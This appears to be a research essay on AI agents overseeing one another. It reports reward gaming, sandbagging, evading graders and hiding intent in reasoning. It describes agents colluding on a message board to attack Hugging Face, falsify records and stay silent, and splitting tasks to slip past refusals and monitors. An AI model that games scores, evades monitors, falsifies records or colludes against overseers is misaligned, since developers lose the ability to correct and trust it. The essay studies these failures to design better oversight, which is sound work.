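Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of openly available models before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning, in which a model earns reward for solving problems. The rate of gaming rose in every pair, by between 32 and 170 per cent. The average increase was 301 per cent in the coding settings and 43 per cent in the others, perhaps because such training includes many coding problems. Part of the increase may reflect greater ability, since some models had made too little progress on the harder tasks before training to game them. Letting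 models reason for longer also increased gaming, but less clearly.

Two remedies reduced gaming but did not solve the problem. Telling models that they could skip an impossible task cut the rate of gaming in the data-entry setting to below 3 per cent for every model except Grok 4, whose rate fell to 7 per cent, but this worked less well for coding. Forbidding the specific form of gaming almost eliminated it in the sales setting but made less difference in the coding settings. Developers could rarely give such a precise instruction, because they would have to know in advance how a model might game the score.

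No model in these settings had to judge another system's work, so they don't show how often overseers would game their rewards. But the scoring program in the data-entry setting checked only that each summary existed and had the right format and length. A developer that checks only whether an overseer has filed a report makes the same mistake.

### Training against a grader

Developers might respond by adding another model that looks for gaming and takes reward away. After OpenAI agents attacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026 while pursuing a better test score, Anderson argued that such a model would not solve the problem. As long as gaming brings high reward, systems have an incentive to do it more subtly or to collude to hide it from the grader.

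The worker from the opening example shows how this can happen. It earns 1 for a proper job, 3 for cutting corners unnoticed and −3 if caught. Suppose it can cut corners in an obvious way, which the grader catches 90 per cent of the time, or a subtle way, caught 20 per cent of the time. The obvious way earns −2.4 on average and the subtle way 1.8, so training replaces the obvious way with the subtle one. If 95 per cent of corner-cutting was obvious before training, the share the grader catches falls from about 87 per cent to 20 per cent.

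Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, gave a small language model coding problems with a loophole and penalised it when a grader flagged cheating. In most runs it learned to cheat anyway. The graders' accuracy before training was a poor predictor of how well they worked during training. Artificial graders that were right only 70 per cent of the time, but made their errors at random, did as well as or better than real graders of equal or higher accuracy. The model could learn which kinds of cheating a real grader tended to miss, but it couldn't learn to predict random errors.

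In three of these runs, the accuracy of the grader used in training fell by 43 per cent. The accuracy of three other graders, not used in the training, fell by 30 to 34 per cent. This is a problem for mutual oversight, because a worker that learns to get past one overseer may also get past others it was not trained against. Training can in effect steer the worker towards blind spots that the overseers share.

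Wong and colleagues also compared penalising flagged work with leaving it out of training. Heavier penalties reduced cheating further but led to more evasion. When the grader was a probe, leaving flagged work out stopped the model from learning to disguise its internal activity, though it still cheated in ways the probe had missed from the start. When the graders were language models, leaving flagged work out did not help. More capable graders and easier problems helped, but no method fully stopped cheating without reducing performance. The experiments used one small model and loopholes the researchers already knew about.

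Grading a model's written reasoning carries a similar risk. OpenAI found that its models' reasoning often included explicit intentions to cheat, but that strong supervision of this reasoning could train the models to hide those intentions while still cheating.

### Graders that only measure

A developer can avoid part of this pressure by keeping a grader out of training and using it only to test the finished model. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* gives an example in which 10 per cent of a developer's training ideas produce an aligned model, and a test passes 90 per cent of aligned models and 10 per cent of misaligned ones. Of 1,000 finished models, 100 are aligned and 90 of those pass. Of the 900 misaligned models, 90 also pass. A model that passes therefore has a 50 per cent chance of being aligned, compared with 10 per cent before the test.

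If the developer trains on the test, and a misaligned model that fails needs only a small change to pass while staying misaligned, training will probably make that change. Nearly every model would then pass, and the chance that a passing model is aligned would stay near 10 per cent.

A developer that holds the test back has to throw away the models that fail it. In the example only 18 per cent pass, so the developer discards between four and five models for each one it keeps. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to the original post, uses a hypothetical cost of $10 billion per training run, which would mean spending more than $40 billion on discarded models for each one kept. The method also depends on the developer having some good ideas for aligning models. If only 1 per cent of models are aligned, and aligned models are twice as likely to pass as the others, a model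 that passes has only about a 2 per cent chance of being aligned.

According to the reply, a developer who doesn't train on the test also gives up a training signal that might have produced more aligned models. In the example, if training on the test raised the share of aligned models from 10 to 60 per cent, the developer would do better to train on it, even if every model then passed and the test became useless. Such a gain is most plausible early in training, before a model can fake the right behaviour. Whether to train on the test therefore depends on whether doing so makes models more aligned or only makes them appear so.

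Keeping a grader out of training is also hard in practice. In *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, Redwood Research criticises Anthropic for repeatedly letting its models' written reasoning (chain of thought) affect their reward by mistake.

Mutual oversight makes it even harder to keep measurement separate from training, because many of its sanctions are themselves training. If an overseer's report leads to lost reward or retraining, the overseer has become a grader that the worker can learn to evade. An overseer kept for measurement can only inform the people who decide whether to use the system. Even then, if they use its findings to choose how to train the next system, some pressure to evade the overseer returns.

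## When groups of agents circumvent safeguards

The worker in the last section learned by itself to evade its grader. Agents can also circumvent a safeguard together, even when each would have respected it alone. Developers can easily miss this because they train and test most systems one at a time.

### Why a group can be less safe than its members

Anderson argues that safety often fails to compose, meaning that a group of agents may lack a safety property that every member has. One reason is that agents can split a harmful task into parts that look harmless. Suppose a burglar wants to know when a family will be on holiday, which lock is on their door and whether their street has cameras. One person in 1,000 is a burglar, and burglars are ten times as likely as other people to ask each of these questions. An overseer that sees one question should put the chance that the asker is a burglar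 at about 1 per cent, rising to about 50 per cent if it sees the same person ask all three. If the burglar sends three agents with one question each, and a different overseer monitors each agent, every overseer will put the chance at about 1 per cent.

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a hacking group had used this method with Claude for espionage. The group had Claude divide the work into harmless-looking tasks and gave these to other Claude agents. This got past both the agents' refusals and Anthropic's monitoring. In mutual oversight, an overseer that reviews only one worker could miss such a plan even if it correctly judged everything it saw.

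A group can also lose information that each member handles fairly well. Suppose five agents work in a line, each seeing only what the previous one produced, and each passes on a safety warning 90 per cent of the time. The warning gets through all five only 59 per cent of the time. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), by researchers at ten universities and companies, studied lines like this, as well as groups that compete for resources or make decisions together. It concludes that groups reproduce failures familiar from human societies without being told to, and that safeguards on individual agents alone cannot prevent them.

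Agents may also copy their peers' misconduct, since seeing others break a rule suggests that breaking it works or that nobody minds. The experimental evidence is mixed. Anderson cites Shen and colleagues, who found that organisations of AI agents often behaved less ethically than the same model did alone, and Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), who found that the spread of bad behaviour between agents was easy to limit. Anderson suspects, however, that realistic spread is hard to simulate.

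Finally, agents may leave it to one another to raise the alarm. Suppose an alert to people is worth 10 to every agent in a group, whoever sends it, and the sender loses 1. A lone agent always sends it, but in a group of ten, each would rather let another do it. In the equilibrium where all ten behave alike, each sends the alert about 23 per cent of the time, and about 8 per cent of the time nobody does. With a thousand agents, that second figure rises to about 10 per cent. A developer can solve this by giving one agent the job, since that agent does best to send the alert every time if the others stay silent.

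### Corrigible alone, incorrigible together

A system is corrigible if it accepts correction from people, including being switched off. *The Off-Switch Game* (2017) gives a reason a system might accept this without being forced to. If the system is unsure what people want, their decision to switch it off is useful information.

For example, suppose an agent finds a deal with a 70 per cent chance of earning its client 10 and a 30 per cent chance of losing 10. Taking the deal at once is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4 on average. If the client can tell good deals from bad ones, asking first is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7, because the client will stop a bad deal. An agent that wants the best for its client will therefore ask first.

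*The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) shows that individually corrigible agents can be incorrigible as a group once each takes account of what the others will do. For example, suppose a second agent, working for a different client, finds the same deal, and only one of them can get it. An agent that acts at once gets the deal before one that asks. If both act at once or both ask, each has an equal chance.

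| | B asks first | B acts at once |
|---|---|---|
| **A asks first** | A 3.5, B 3.5 | A 0, B 4 |
| **A acts at once** | A 4, B 0 | A 2, B 2 |

Each agent now does better by acting immediately, whatever the other does. In the only equilibrium, neither agent asks first, and each gets 2 instead of 3.5. Three times in ten, one of them takes a bad deal that its client would have stopped.

Agrawal and colleagues show only that this can happen. Their framework assumes that agents choose strategically, and their example also requires that the agents serve different clients and that an agent that stops to ask loses the deal to a faster rival. If both agents cared about the clients' combined gain, asking would be worth 7 and acting at once 4, so neither would have a reason to rush. A program that held every deal until a client approved it would also remove the advantage of speed. AI overseers could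 face the same pressure if those that stop to consult people earn less than those that don't.

An agent's willingness to ask also depends on how much it trusts the person's judgement. In the example, even an agent working alone would stop asking if it expected its client to misjudge more than 30 per cent of deals. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop, 2025) models two agents that can always ask a person for supervision. It derives what one agent must believe about the game and about human rationality to remain corrigible when the other is an adversary.

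### The attack on Hugging Face

The best-documented case of a group circumventing safeguards is the attack by OpenAI agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The chief scientist of Redwood Research and two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated the attack at OpenAI's offices and described their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

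In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of whether AI systems can exploit known software vulnerabilities. Each agent had its own task, and OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated. The test's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks are impossible to solve in the intended way. Agents given these tasks looked for ways to cheat, noticed one another and set up a message board. Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

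Most of the attackers wanted to learn how OpenAI would score their work. They believed a grader would read the records of their actions and fail them for cheating, although OpenAI had not set up such a grader. At least 20 per cent of the agents showed a clear interest in falsifying their records, and about 7 per cent managed it in small tests. This matters for mutual oversight because overseers often have to rely on such records.

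On 11 July, participation in the attack rose quickly from about 20 per cent of the agents on the board to over 90 per cent after one agent reported a first success. The second figure refers to 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, and some of them may have taken part only briefly. The jump resembles a population crossing a tipping point, but it could also have happened without agents influencing one another's attitudes, because the first success made the attack look more useful to all of them. About 95 per cent of the agents involved were copies of one internal research model, so they may also have reacted alike to the news.

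The agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but these doubts rarely changed what they did. One agent noted that the attack was out of scope, then reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Wijk and colleagues used an AI model to classify the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack during the busiest hour. The model classified 97 as seeking information about the scoring, 25 as following an assignment from another agent, and 21 as wanting to help their peers. An agent could have several motives, and the investigators had little time to check the results.

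Some agents put the group ahead of their own tasks. One agent had promised to run an experiment that would almost certainly make it fail its task, then tried to delay. Another urged it to keep its promise because the result would help hundreds of others, and the first agent's reasoning suggests that it gave in. OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate in certain cases. According to Anderson, OpenAI believes that training agents to work under a coordinating agent was an important reason they deferred to one another.

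### Objections inside the group

The agents checked one another, but mostly to protect their shared project. They developed standard messages for claiming work, asking others to wait and vetoing a plan. In one case, a veto protected someone outside the group. An agent asked the board whether it could email the owner of a private dataset to request access. A second agent vetoed this as unwanted contact or manipulation, and the first obeyed. The second agent had probably taken part in the attack, so it was objecting only to the email.

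Other checks were little more than a formality. One agent announced a risky step, gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and treated their silence as consent. Under the quorum rules described earlier, silence would have blocked the step. After one agent accidentally posted under another's name, at least 19 agents adopted digital signatures so others could verify who sent a message. But at least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

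Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that recognised the attack as malicious and refused to take part, and another that continued but avoided deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines. They do not say how many agents refused in total. They searched about 1,300 transcripts using AI tools, which may have missed some cases, and found only three to six agents that considered alerting people. None of them did. One agent decided that reporting was not its task, and others saw no way to report but did not look for one. Some reported problems to the message board instead, as if the other agents were the proper authority.

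Shared responsibility is a weak explanation for this silence. In the earlier example, a group of a thousand agents would still send an alert nine times in ten, because each agent valued the alert. Complete silence is more likely if these agents saw almost no value in alerting people or believed they couldn't.

Nobody had assigned the agents to oversee one another, so the case did not test mutual oversight. People were not watching closely either. Anderson writes that OpenAI had deliberately disabled monitoring systems for the evaluation. Wijk and colleagues confirm only that OpenAI had turned off the filters for dangerous cyber activity on GPT-5.6 Sol, which accounted for about 5 per cent of the agents involved. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that agents had used an earlier message board throughout May and June, and that OpenAI's staff failed to notice for weeks.

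The group also re-formed easily. On 6 July, OpenAI replaced the software that hosted the earlier board, which erased the board's messages. OpenAI restarted its tests the next day, and by the end of 8 July agents had created two new boards. The agents that created the second did not know about the first. This is weak evidence about other models or tasks, but it suggests that the cooperation did not depend on one lucky discovery. Anderson worries that removing such groups will leave the most persistent ones, and that groups will tend to have ambitious goals because agents with ambitious goals need the most help. The attack gives only mixed support for the second idea, since the agents kept to the modest goal of passing a test.

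### A wiki, a software project and eight simulations

In another OpenAI test, agents wrote to a public wiki for German-speaking software developers between 24 May and 2 July 2026. In *The Mechanics of a Swarm*, Lütje (2026) studied 14,591 archived revisions and estimated that they came from about 880 runs of the test. Within a day, the agents settled on common formats for sharing information. Lütje found no reliable link between coordination and recorded progress, though the archive doesn't show whether the agents' answers were correct. In 537 revisions the agents wrote about the end of their own runs, but they never discussed whether their actions were permitted. The archive contains only what they posted, so they may have considered this privately.

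It is also hard to prove from the wiki that agents copy one another. Among newcomers whose first page lacked the labels other agents used to coordinate, Lütje found that 40.2 per cent of those that later adopted the labels had previously requested pages containing them, compared with 31.7 per cent of those that never adopted them. Lütje first took this as a sign that the practice had spread from agent to agent, but withdrew that interpretation because agents chose which pages to visit and might have behaved alike anyway.

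The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, had a similar incident from 25 to 28 July. The programmer Willison (2026) quotes its report of unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 19 of 122 attempts at two cyber challenges. The institute knows of no real-world harm. Anderson adds that instances of Anthropic's Mythos 5 coordinated with agents in other runs through public code repositories. *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (Schneier, 2026) describes the most serious case, in which an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. A human maintainer noticed and refused to approve it. Unlike the agents on OpenAI's message board, the maintainer had a clear duty to review the code and the power to reject it.

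Emergence AI, which ran the five simulated towns, has since run eight simulations of how leading models handle cybersecurity threats. *AI agents collude to bypass guardrails, a new study shows* (Angelo, 2026) reports the company's conclusion that agents can easily team up to get around safety restrictions. The company has a commercial interest in such findings. Tech Monitor notes that it sells businesses agents and systems for coordinating them, and that its earlier study emphasised the need for stronger guardrails. The conclusion fits the real incidents, but researchers without that interest need to confirm it.

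### Bad influence or missing oversight

These cases may show that AI agents reinforce one another's misconduct by default, in which case any peers a developer adds may join in. Or the agents may have failed to restrain one another because nobody had given them a duty to object, a way to reach people or the power to stop anything. Mutual oversight would supply all three, so it is much more promising if the second explanation is right.

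Some agents cited their peers' participation as a reason to continue, which directly supports the first reading. But the high rate of joining does not show how much difference the peers made. Agents were unlikely to find the message board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so those 533 were not a typical sample. For comparison, Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol attempted to cheat in 12.6 per cent of the UK institute's cybersecurity tests. The gap between that figure and 90 per cent cannot measure peer influence, because the tasks, the definition of misconduct and most of the agents differed.

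Some agents said they did not alert people because they lacked a duty or a channel, and the agent that wanted to send an email obeyed a veto, which supports the second reading. But this reading explains why agents stayed silent better than why they joined the attack. An agent can decline to take part without any duty, channel or power, yet more than 90 per cent joined. The agents also did not look for a way to report, which suggests that a channel alone would not have been enough. A formal duty may not be enough either, because models in the peer-preservation experiments sometimes protected another system even when that meant disobeying their instructions.

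Researchers could test the two readings by repeating the tasks in a sealed environment. They could give randomly chosen agents a duty to report misconduct, a direct way to contact people and the power to halt shared work, and vary whether agents could see what their peers were doing. If the chosen agents reported the others, that would support the second reading. If they joined in the misconduct, and did so more often when they could see their peers, that would support the first. The researchers would need to try several models, because copies of one model might all accept the duty or all abandon it.

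## Checking the overseers and narrowing the range of outcomes

An overseer with a duty to report may still neglect it, so something has to check the overseer. That checker needs checking too, and the chain seems to have no end. The economist Leonid Hurwicz discussed this old problem in his 2007 Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* reports that the leading AI companies expect to hand safety work over to AI systems, which makes the problem more pressing.

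### Where the checking can stop

People can end the chain by repeating a small random sample of the overseers' checks. Suppose an overseer saves 1 point by approving a piece of work unread but loses 100 if a person finds out. It does better to read the work if the chance of being caught is above 1 per cent. A company whose AI systems carry out 10,000 reviews a day would then need people to repeat just over 100 of them.

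This assumes that people always recognise a neglected review. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example in which an auditor inspects 8 of a company's 20 controls and spots a fault in an inspected control 80 per cent of the time. The chance of catching a given fault in one audit is 32 per cent (0.8 × 8/20). Because the fault persists, the chance rises to 69 per cent over three annual audits (1 − 0.68³). Random sampling is therefore good at catching an overseer that keeps making the same mistake, but it will usually miss a single disastrous approval.

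Human auditors have incentives too. Before the 2008 financial crash, banks paid credit-rating agencies to rate their packages of loans, and switched to a more compliant agency if one refused to give the top rating. In *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, Scholl expects a market in AI auditors to put speed and cost ahead of safety in the same way.

A designer could instead close the chain into a ring, with the first overseer checking the last. This ends the regress, but the outcome is still uncertain because the ring, like the game between the two watchers, has two equilibria. Skipping checks is risky if the other overseers do theirs and safe if none of them do. Human spot checks also help here because they make skipping risky even when the rest of the ring has stopped checking.

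Some checks need very little trust. A short, well-tested program can verify every step of a formal proof, no matter who wrote it or why. An untrusted AI system could therefore write payroll software and also prove that the software never pays anyone twice. But a proof covers only a precisely stated property, and nobody knows how to state "this agent is not deceiving us" precisely.

Hardware can also replace some of the trust an auditor and a developer would otherwise need in each other. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes an audit of Google's Gemini that AVERI, an independent auditing institute, ran in a sealed part of Google's computers. Hardware attestation, in which a chip certifies what software it is running, let both sides approve the code before the encrypted questions and the model's weights went in. Google never saw the questions, and AVERI never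 saw the weights. Outsiders still have to trust AVERI's choice of questions and its grading, because Google received the results in confidence.

### An investigation that relied on a model under investigation

Wijk and colleagues faced the regress when they investigated the attack on Hugging Face. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens (word fragments) long, and 1.2 million entries from the message board. This was too much for people to read in the six days they spent at OpenAI, so they gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had itself taken part in the attack. These agents often managed other agents, and together they produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. The work used about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI provided free.

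The analysis agents made mistakes that the investigators did not notice for some time. The agents also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about, which may have made the attackers' reasoning look better than it was. The investigators found no case of GPT-5.6 Sol lying to them, but were not confident that they would have noticed. They worried that reading about so much collusion might have encouraged the analysis agents to collude.

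The investigators checked what they could by hand and rewrote their instructions to the agents, which helped somewhat. They also drew 100 messages at random, looked for the action that had produced each one, and concluded that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity on the board. A small sample can show that records are nearly complete, but not that a thousand pages of summaries are fair. The investigators thought that a reasonable person with enough time would have avoided most of the agents' errors, but that they couldn't have done the investigation in the time they had without AI.

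### How reliably AI audits AI

In *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, Hall and Thompson (2026) measured how far people can rely on this kind of help. They asked five models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, to find the misbehaviour that human reviewers had labelled in METR's collection of agent transcripts. When they allowed false alarms on 5 per cent of harmless transcripts, the best auditors caught nearly all the reward gaming and about 80 per cent of the sandbagging, in which an agent hides what it can do.

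Most of the sandbagging came from models that had been instructed to sabotage a task. The dataset's creators then edited those instructions out of the models' reasoning. Auditors might be worse at detecting sandbagging that arises without instructions. Two other models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, refused to review the transcripts, though different instructions might have changed that. Hall and Thompson have only begun to study whether models judge others from the same company more leniently.

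Even at these error rates, most flagged transcripts would be harmless where misbehaviour is rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 transcripts contain sandbagging. The auditor would flag 80 of them along with 495 harmless ones. If people have time to read 100 of the flagged transcripts, they will find about 14 cases. With a more sensitive auditor that caught 95 cases but flagged 10 per cent of the harmless transcripts, they would find only about 9. *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring* (Jin, Sokol and Wagman, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about regulators that use AI to detect violations. When people with limited time must review what the AI flags, false alarms matter as much as detection, and a partial investment in monitoring can produce a backlog instead of deterrence.

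Hall and Thompson consider AI auditors much more useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is. If an auditor flags a share *F* of all transcripts, catches a share *s* of the bad ones and wrongly flags a share *f* of the others, the true share of bad ones is (*F* − *f*)/(*s* − *f*). In the example, this gives (5.75 − 5)/(80 − 5), or 1 per cent, which is correct. But if the false-alarm rate were 4 per cent, the same number of flags would mean that 2.3 per cent of transcripts were bad. A developer therefore has to know the auditor's error rates very precisely when misbehaviour is rare.

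AI systems can also audit a whole model by questioning it and examining its internal activity. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an agent that uncovered a model's hidden goal in 13 per cent of attempts. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised this to 42 per cent. In an Anthropic test of five models, a person working with an AI auditor identified the three saboteurs and cleared the two harmless models. That is encouraging, but the sabotage was overt, and someone who knew that three of the five were saboteurs would have had a one in ten chance of guessing which.

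### Monitoring inside the laboratories

AI companies already use AI to watch the agents that write their code. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab’s own code* summarises an analysis by researchers at the University of Oxford and SaferAI, based on what the companies have published. OpenAI monitors about 99.9 per cent of its internal coding traffic with one of its most capable reasoning models, and the review arrives about 30 minutes after a session. Anthropic uses several layers of monitoring, and its staff read roughly thirty summaries a week.

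High coverage does not prevent harm if the warning comes too late. By the time the monitor reports, a colleague may already have approved the code and added it to the company's software. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), based on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, notes that agents act so quickly and across so many systems that a small mistake can spread. Staff also read very few summaries. If one in 1,000 concealed a serious problem and staff chose thirty a week at random, they would have a 3 per cent chance of seeing one each week.

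The Oxford and SaferAI researchers also identify subtler weaknesses. Human reviewers receive an agent's explanation together with its code, and tend to accept the explanation. A new model may behave differently from the old one as soon as it arrives, while the monitor still applies rules written for the old one. And because agents write many of the tests, the tests can have the same blind spots as the agents. The researchers assume that problems arise from people doing their best under pressure, so their analysis doesn't cover an agent that deliberately evades its monitors.

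Joshua Gans and Richard Holden do cover that case in a working paper described in Market Business News' *AI agent audits depend on records the agent cannot erase*. In their model, even infrequent random audits can deter every type of agent if evidence survives attempts to hide it, the agent can't find out in advance which actions the developer will audit, and the penalty is large enough. Without lasting evidence, more audits deter some agents but lead the rest to hide their actions more carefully. A developer that then catches fewer of the remaining violators can't conclude that there are fewer of them. The model is untested, but the July agents' attempts to falsify their records show why lasting evidence matters.

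### When learning has to settle

Audits show what overseers are doing now. To know how the overseers will eventually behave, a developer needs a game in which learning can't cycle. Potential games have this property. In a potential game, whenever one player alone changes strategy, a single function of everyone's strategies, called the potential, changes by exactly as much as that player's payoff.

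The game between the two watchers is an example, with this potential:

| | B watches | B doesn't watch |
|---|---|---|
| **A watches** | 2 | −1 |
| **A doesn't watch** | −1 | 0 |

If B watches and A starts to watch as well, A's payoff rises from 0 to 3, and the potential also rises by 3, from −1 to 2. The other moves match in the same way. So if the players change strategy one at a time, and only when they gain, every change raises the potential. They can never return to a box they have left, and since there are only four boxes, they must eventually stop. They stop at a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing alone. If both change at once, they may never stop. When only A is watching, A would gain by stopping and B would gain by starting, so they could swap places for ever.

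A potential guarantees that learning settles, but it may settle on a bad outcome. This potential has two peaks, 2 where both watch and 0 where neither does. The earlier payment of 2 for watching changes the values to 6 where both watch, 1 where only one does and 0 where neither does, which leaves a single peak where both watch.

The inspection game has no potential. Starting from an honest worker and an idle overseer, the worker gains 4 by cheating, the overseer gains 4 by inspecting, the worker gains 12 by returning to honest work, and the overseer gains 1 by going idle again. Both are back where they started, but a potential would have had to rise by 21. Any game in which players can gain at every step of a loop has no potential for the same reason.

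### The Oversight Game

In *The Oversight Game*, Overman and Bayati (2025) use potential games to study an AI agent and a human overseer. At each step, the agent either acts on its own or asks first, and at the same moment the overseer chooses either to trust the agent or to oversee it. If the agent asks and the overseer has chosen to oversee, the overseer can replace the agent's action or shut the agent down. Otherwise the action goes ahead, so the overseer cannot stop an agent that doesn't ask.

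Their first theorem assumes that the game has a potential in every situation that can arise. Each side's long-run payoff is then the potential plus a remainder that its own choices can't affect. The theorem also assumes that the overseer's remainder never falls when the agent acts instead of asking, so the overseer gets no separate benefit from being asked. Under these assumptions, if the agent does at least as well by acting alone in some situation as by asking, the overseer does too. This is because the agent can't change its own remainder, so any gain must come from the potential, which the overseer shares.

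The second theorem gives both players the same reward, with a penalty for each unsafe action and small penalties for asking and overseeing. It assumes that at least one pair of strategies never leads to an unsafe action. The safe pair with the lowest total penalty is then an equilibrium among the safe pairs, meaning that neither player can lower that total by changing strategy alone without risking an unsafe action.

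The theorem doesn't rule out an unsafe equilibrium. In one of Overman and Bayati's experiments, an unsafe action lowered both players' payoffs by 50, while asking and overseeing each lowered them by 0.1. In a single step where the agent's planned action is unsafe, each player gets −0.2 if the agent asks and the overseer oversees. If they do neither, each gets −50, and a player who changed alone would get −50.1. Doing neither is therefore an equilibrium however large the penalty for unsafe actions. But its basin of attraction is tiny, because asking becomes worthwhile once the overseer oversees more than 0.2 per cent of the time (0.1/50), and a larger penalty shrinks the basin further.

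In practice, training led to the safe outcome. Overman and Bayati trained two copies of a language model, one as the agent and one as the overseer in the human's role, on tasks such as giving guests access to a smart lock. On 30 tasks not used in training, the agent asked on 99.4 per cent of risky steps and the overseer oversaw 99.8 per cent of them, compared with 3.9 and 2.7 per cent of safe steps. This is good evidence that two learners can coordinate, but we can learn little from it about the quality of oversight, because the tasks were built so that oversight always prevented the harm.

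Rival AI systems may not meet the assumptions, because a worker that wants to cut corners and an overseer rewarded for catching it are playing something close to the inspection game. Overman and Bayati allow for small private interests, worth up to *κ* per step, and show that the overseer's loss is then at most 4*κ*/(1 − *γ*), where *γ* is how much each step counts compared with the one before. With *γ* at 0.99 and *κ* at only 0.1, the loss could be as high as 40, close to the penalty for an unsafe action.

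Giving rivals a shared reward can also discourage the overseer from reporting unsafe actions. In the theorem, every unsafe action incurs a penalty, but a developer can penalise only those it knows about. If the developer learns of them from the overseer, both systems avoid the penalty when the overseer doesn't report them.

### Removing bad outcomes without predicting the exact one

A developer that can't tell which equilibrium it will get can plan for the worst one. Das, Yu and Zhang (2026) do this for fraud in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, designing audits for the worst equilibrium the audited parties could choose. Several simpler measures for AI overseers follow the same principle, though the evidence for them is uneven.

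One measure is a channel for objections that someone reads. Neglect was an equilibrium between the two watchers because a report counted only if both logs supported it. If a person investigates every report, watching can be worthwhile even when the other watcher doesn't, and the bad equilibrium can disappear. There is no direct evidence that AI agents would use such a channel. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) reports a related result, that one sentence stating the rule stopped cheating in every model tested, with or without pressure. But the July agents also had clear instructions about which methods were allowed, and they went to great lengths to get round them. Gans and Holden's model supports giving agents credit for stopping when they can't complete a task safely, which would give agents with impossible tasks a better option than cheating.

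Graduated sanctions begin with a small penalty and increase it for repeated faults. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom found them in many communities that had managed shared pastures, forests or fisheries for generations. A mild first penalty might make AI overseers more willing to report peers they would otherwise protect, and a false accusation would do less damage. But an agent that runs for an hour may commit only one offence, so the developer would have to keep a record for the model as a whole. How AI overseers respond to graduated sanctions is an open question.

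The case for rotating pairings as a defence against collusion comes mainly from theory and human institutions. Rotation does little if each new partner is a copy of the last, and the July agents formed new groups without needing their old partners.

Planted test cases have better support. *Imperfect Recall and AI delegation* shows in a theoretical model that hiding whether a task is real can lead misaligned agents to reveal themselves or to behave well. With the worker's payoffs from the inspection game, an agent behaves if at least a quarter of its tasks are tests and it can't tell which. But if it recognises half the tests, the other half make up only a seventh of the tasks it is unsure about, and it will misbehave on those tasks. To prevent this, the developer would have to raise the share of tests to 40 per cent.

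Realism is therefore crucial, but hard to achieve. Anthropic had a model compare transcripts of simulated and real coding tasks and choose the more realistic. The model chose the simulation 4.6 per cent of the time, and 32.8 per cent of the time when the simulation used real instructions, tools and code. If it couldn't tell them apart, it would have chosen the simulation half the time. An agent being tested has no real task beside it for comparison, so it may find tests harder to recognise than this model did.

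Decoys work in a similar way. *Mean field games as a tool for AI safety* (2026), a mathematical model of the July attack, warns that agents have a strong incentive to attack an audit they believe is real and can reach. Announcing that nobody will check for cheating would remove that incentive but encourage cheating. The paper favours planting false records that alert the developer when an agent uses them, because these make agents think they are more likely to be caught. The model assumes this perceived risk is a known constant, so it can't show how much a real decoy would change an agent's behaviour.

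The last measure is to deploy the systems in stages and set a rule in advance for when to stop. If a group of overseers handles 300 independent tasks without a serious failure, the developer can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below 1 per cent. At 10,000 tasks a day, a rate below 1 per cent could still mean up to 100 failures daily, so each stage needs a longer run without serious failures than the one before. The calculation also assumes that a larger group behaves like a smaller one. There is reason to doubt this, because groups can have tipping points and norms can collapse after a long quiet period. Evidence from real deployments of mutual oversight is missing.

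Someone must also have the power to stop an AI system. The Oxford and SaferAI researchers found a named role that can approve a model for temporary use before an audit is complete, but no public record of who could withdraw that approval. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report funded by the Australian government, explains why stopping agents gets harder when those from different organisations interact. A company that runs every agent can halt them all. Companies that share a platform have to agree on rules for halting agents. On the open internet, no central authority governs the agents, and a company's rules for stopping them apply only to its own.
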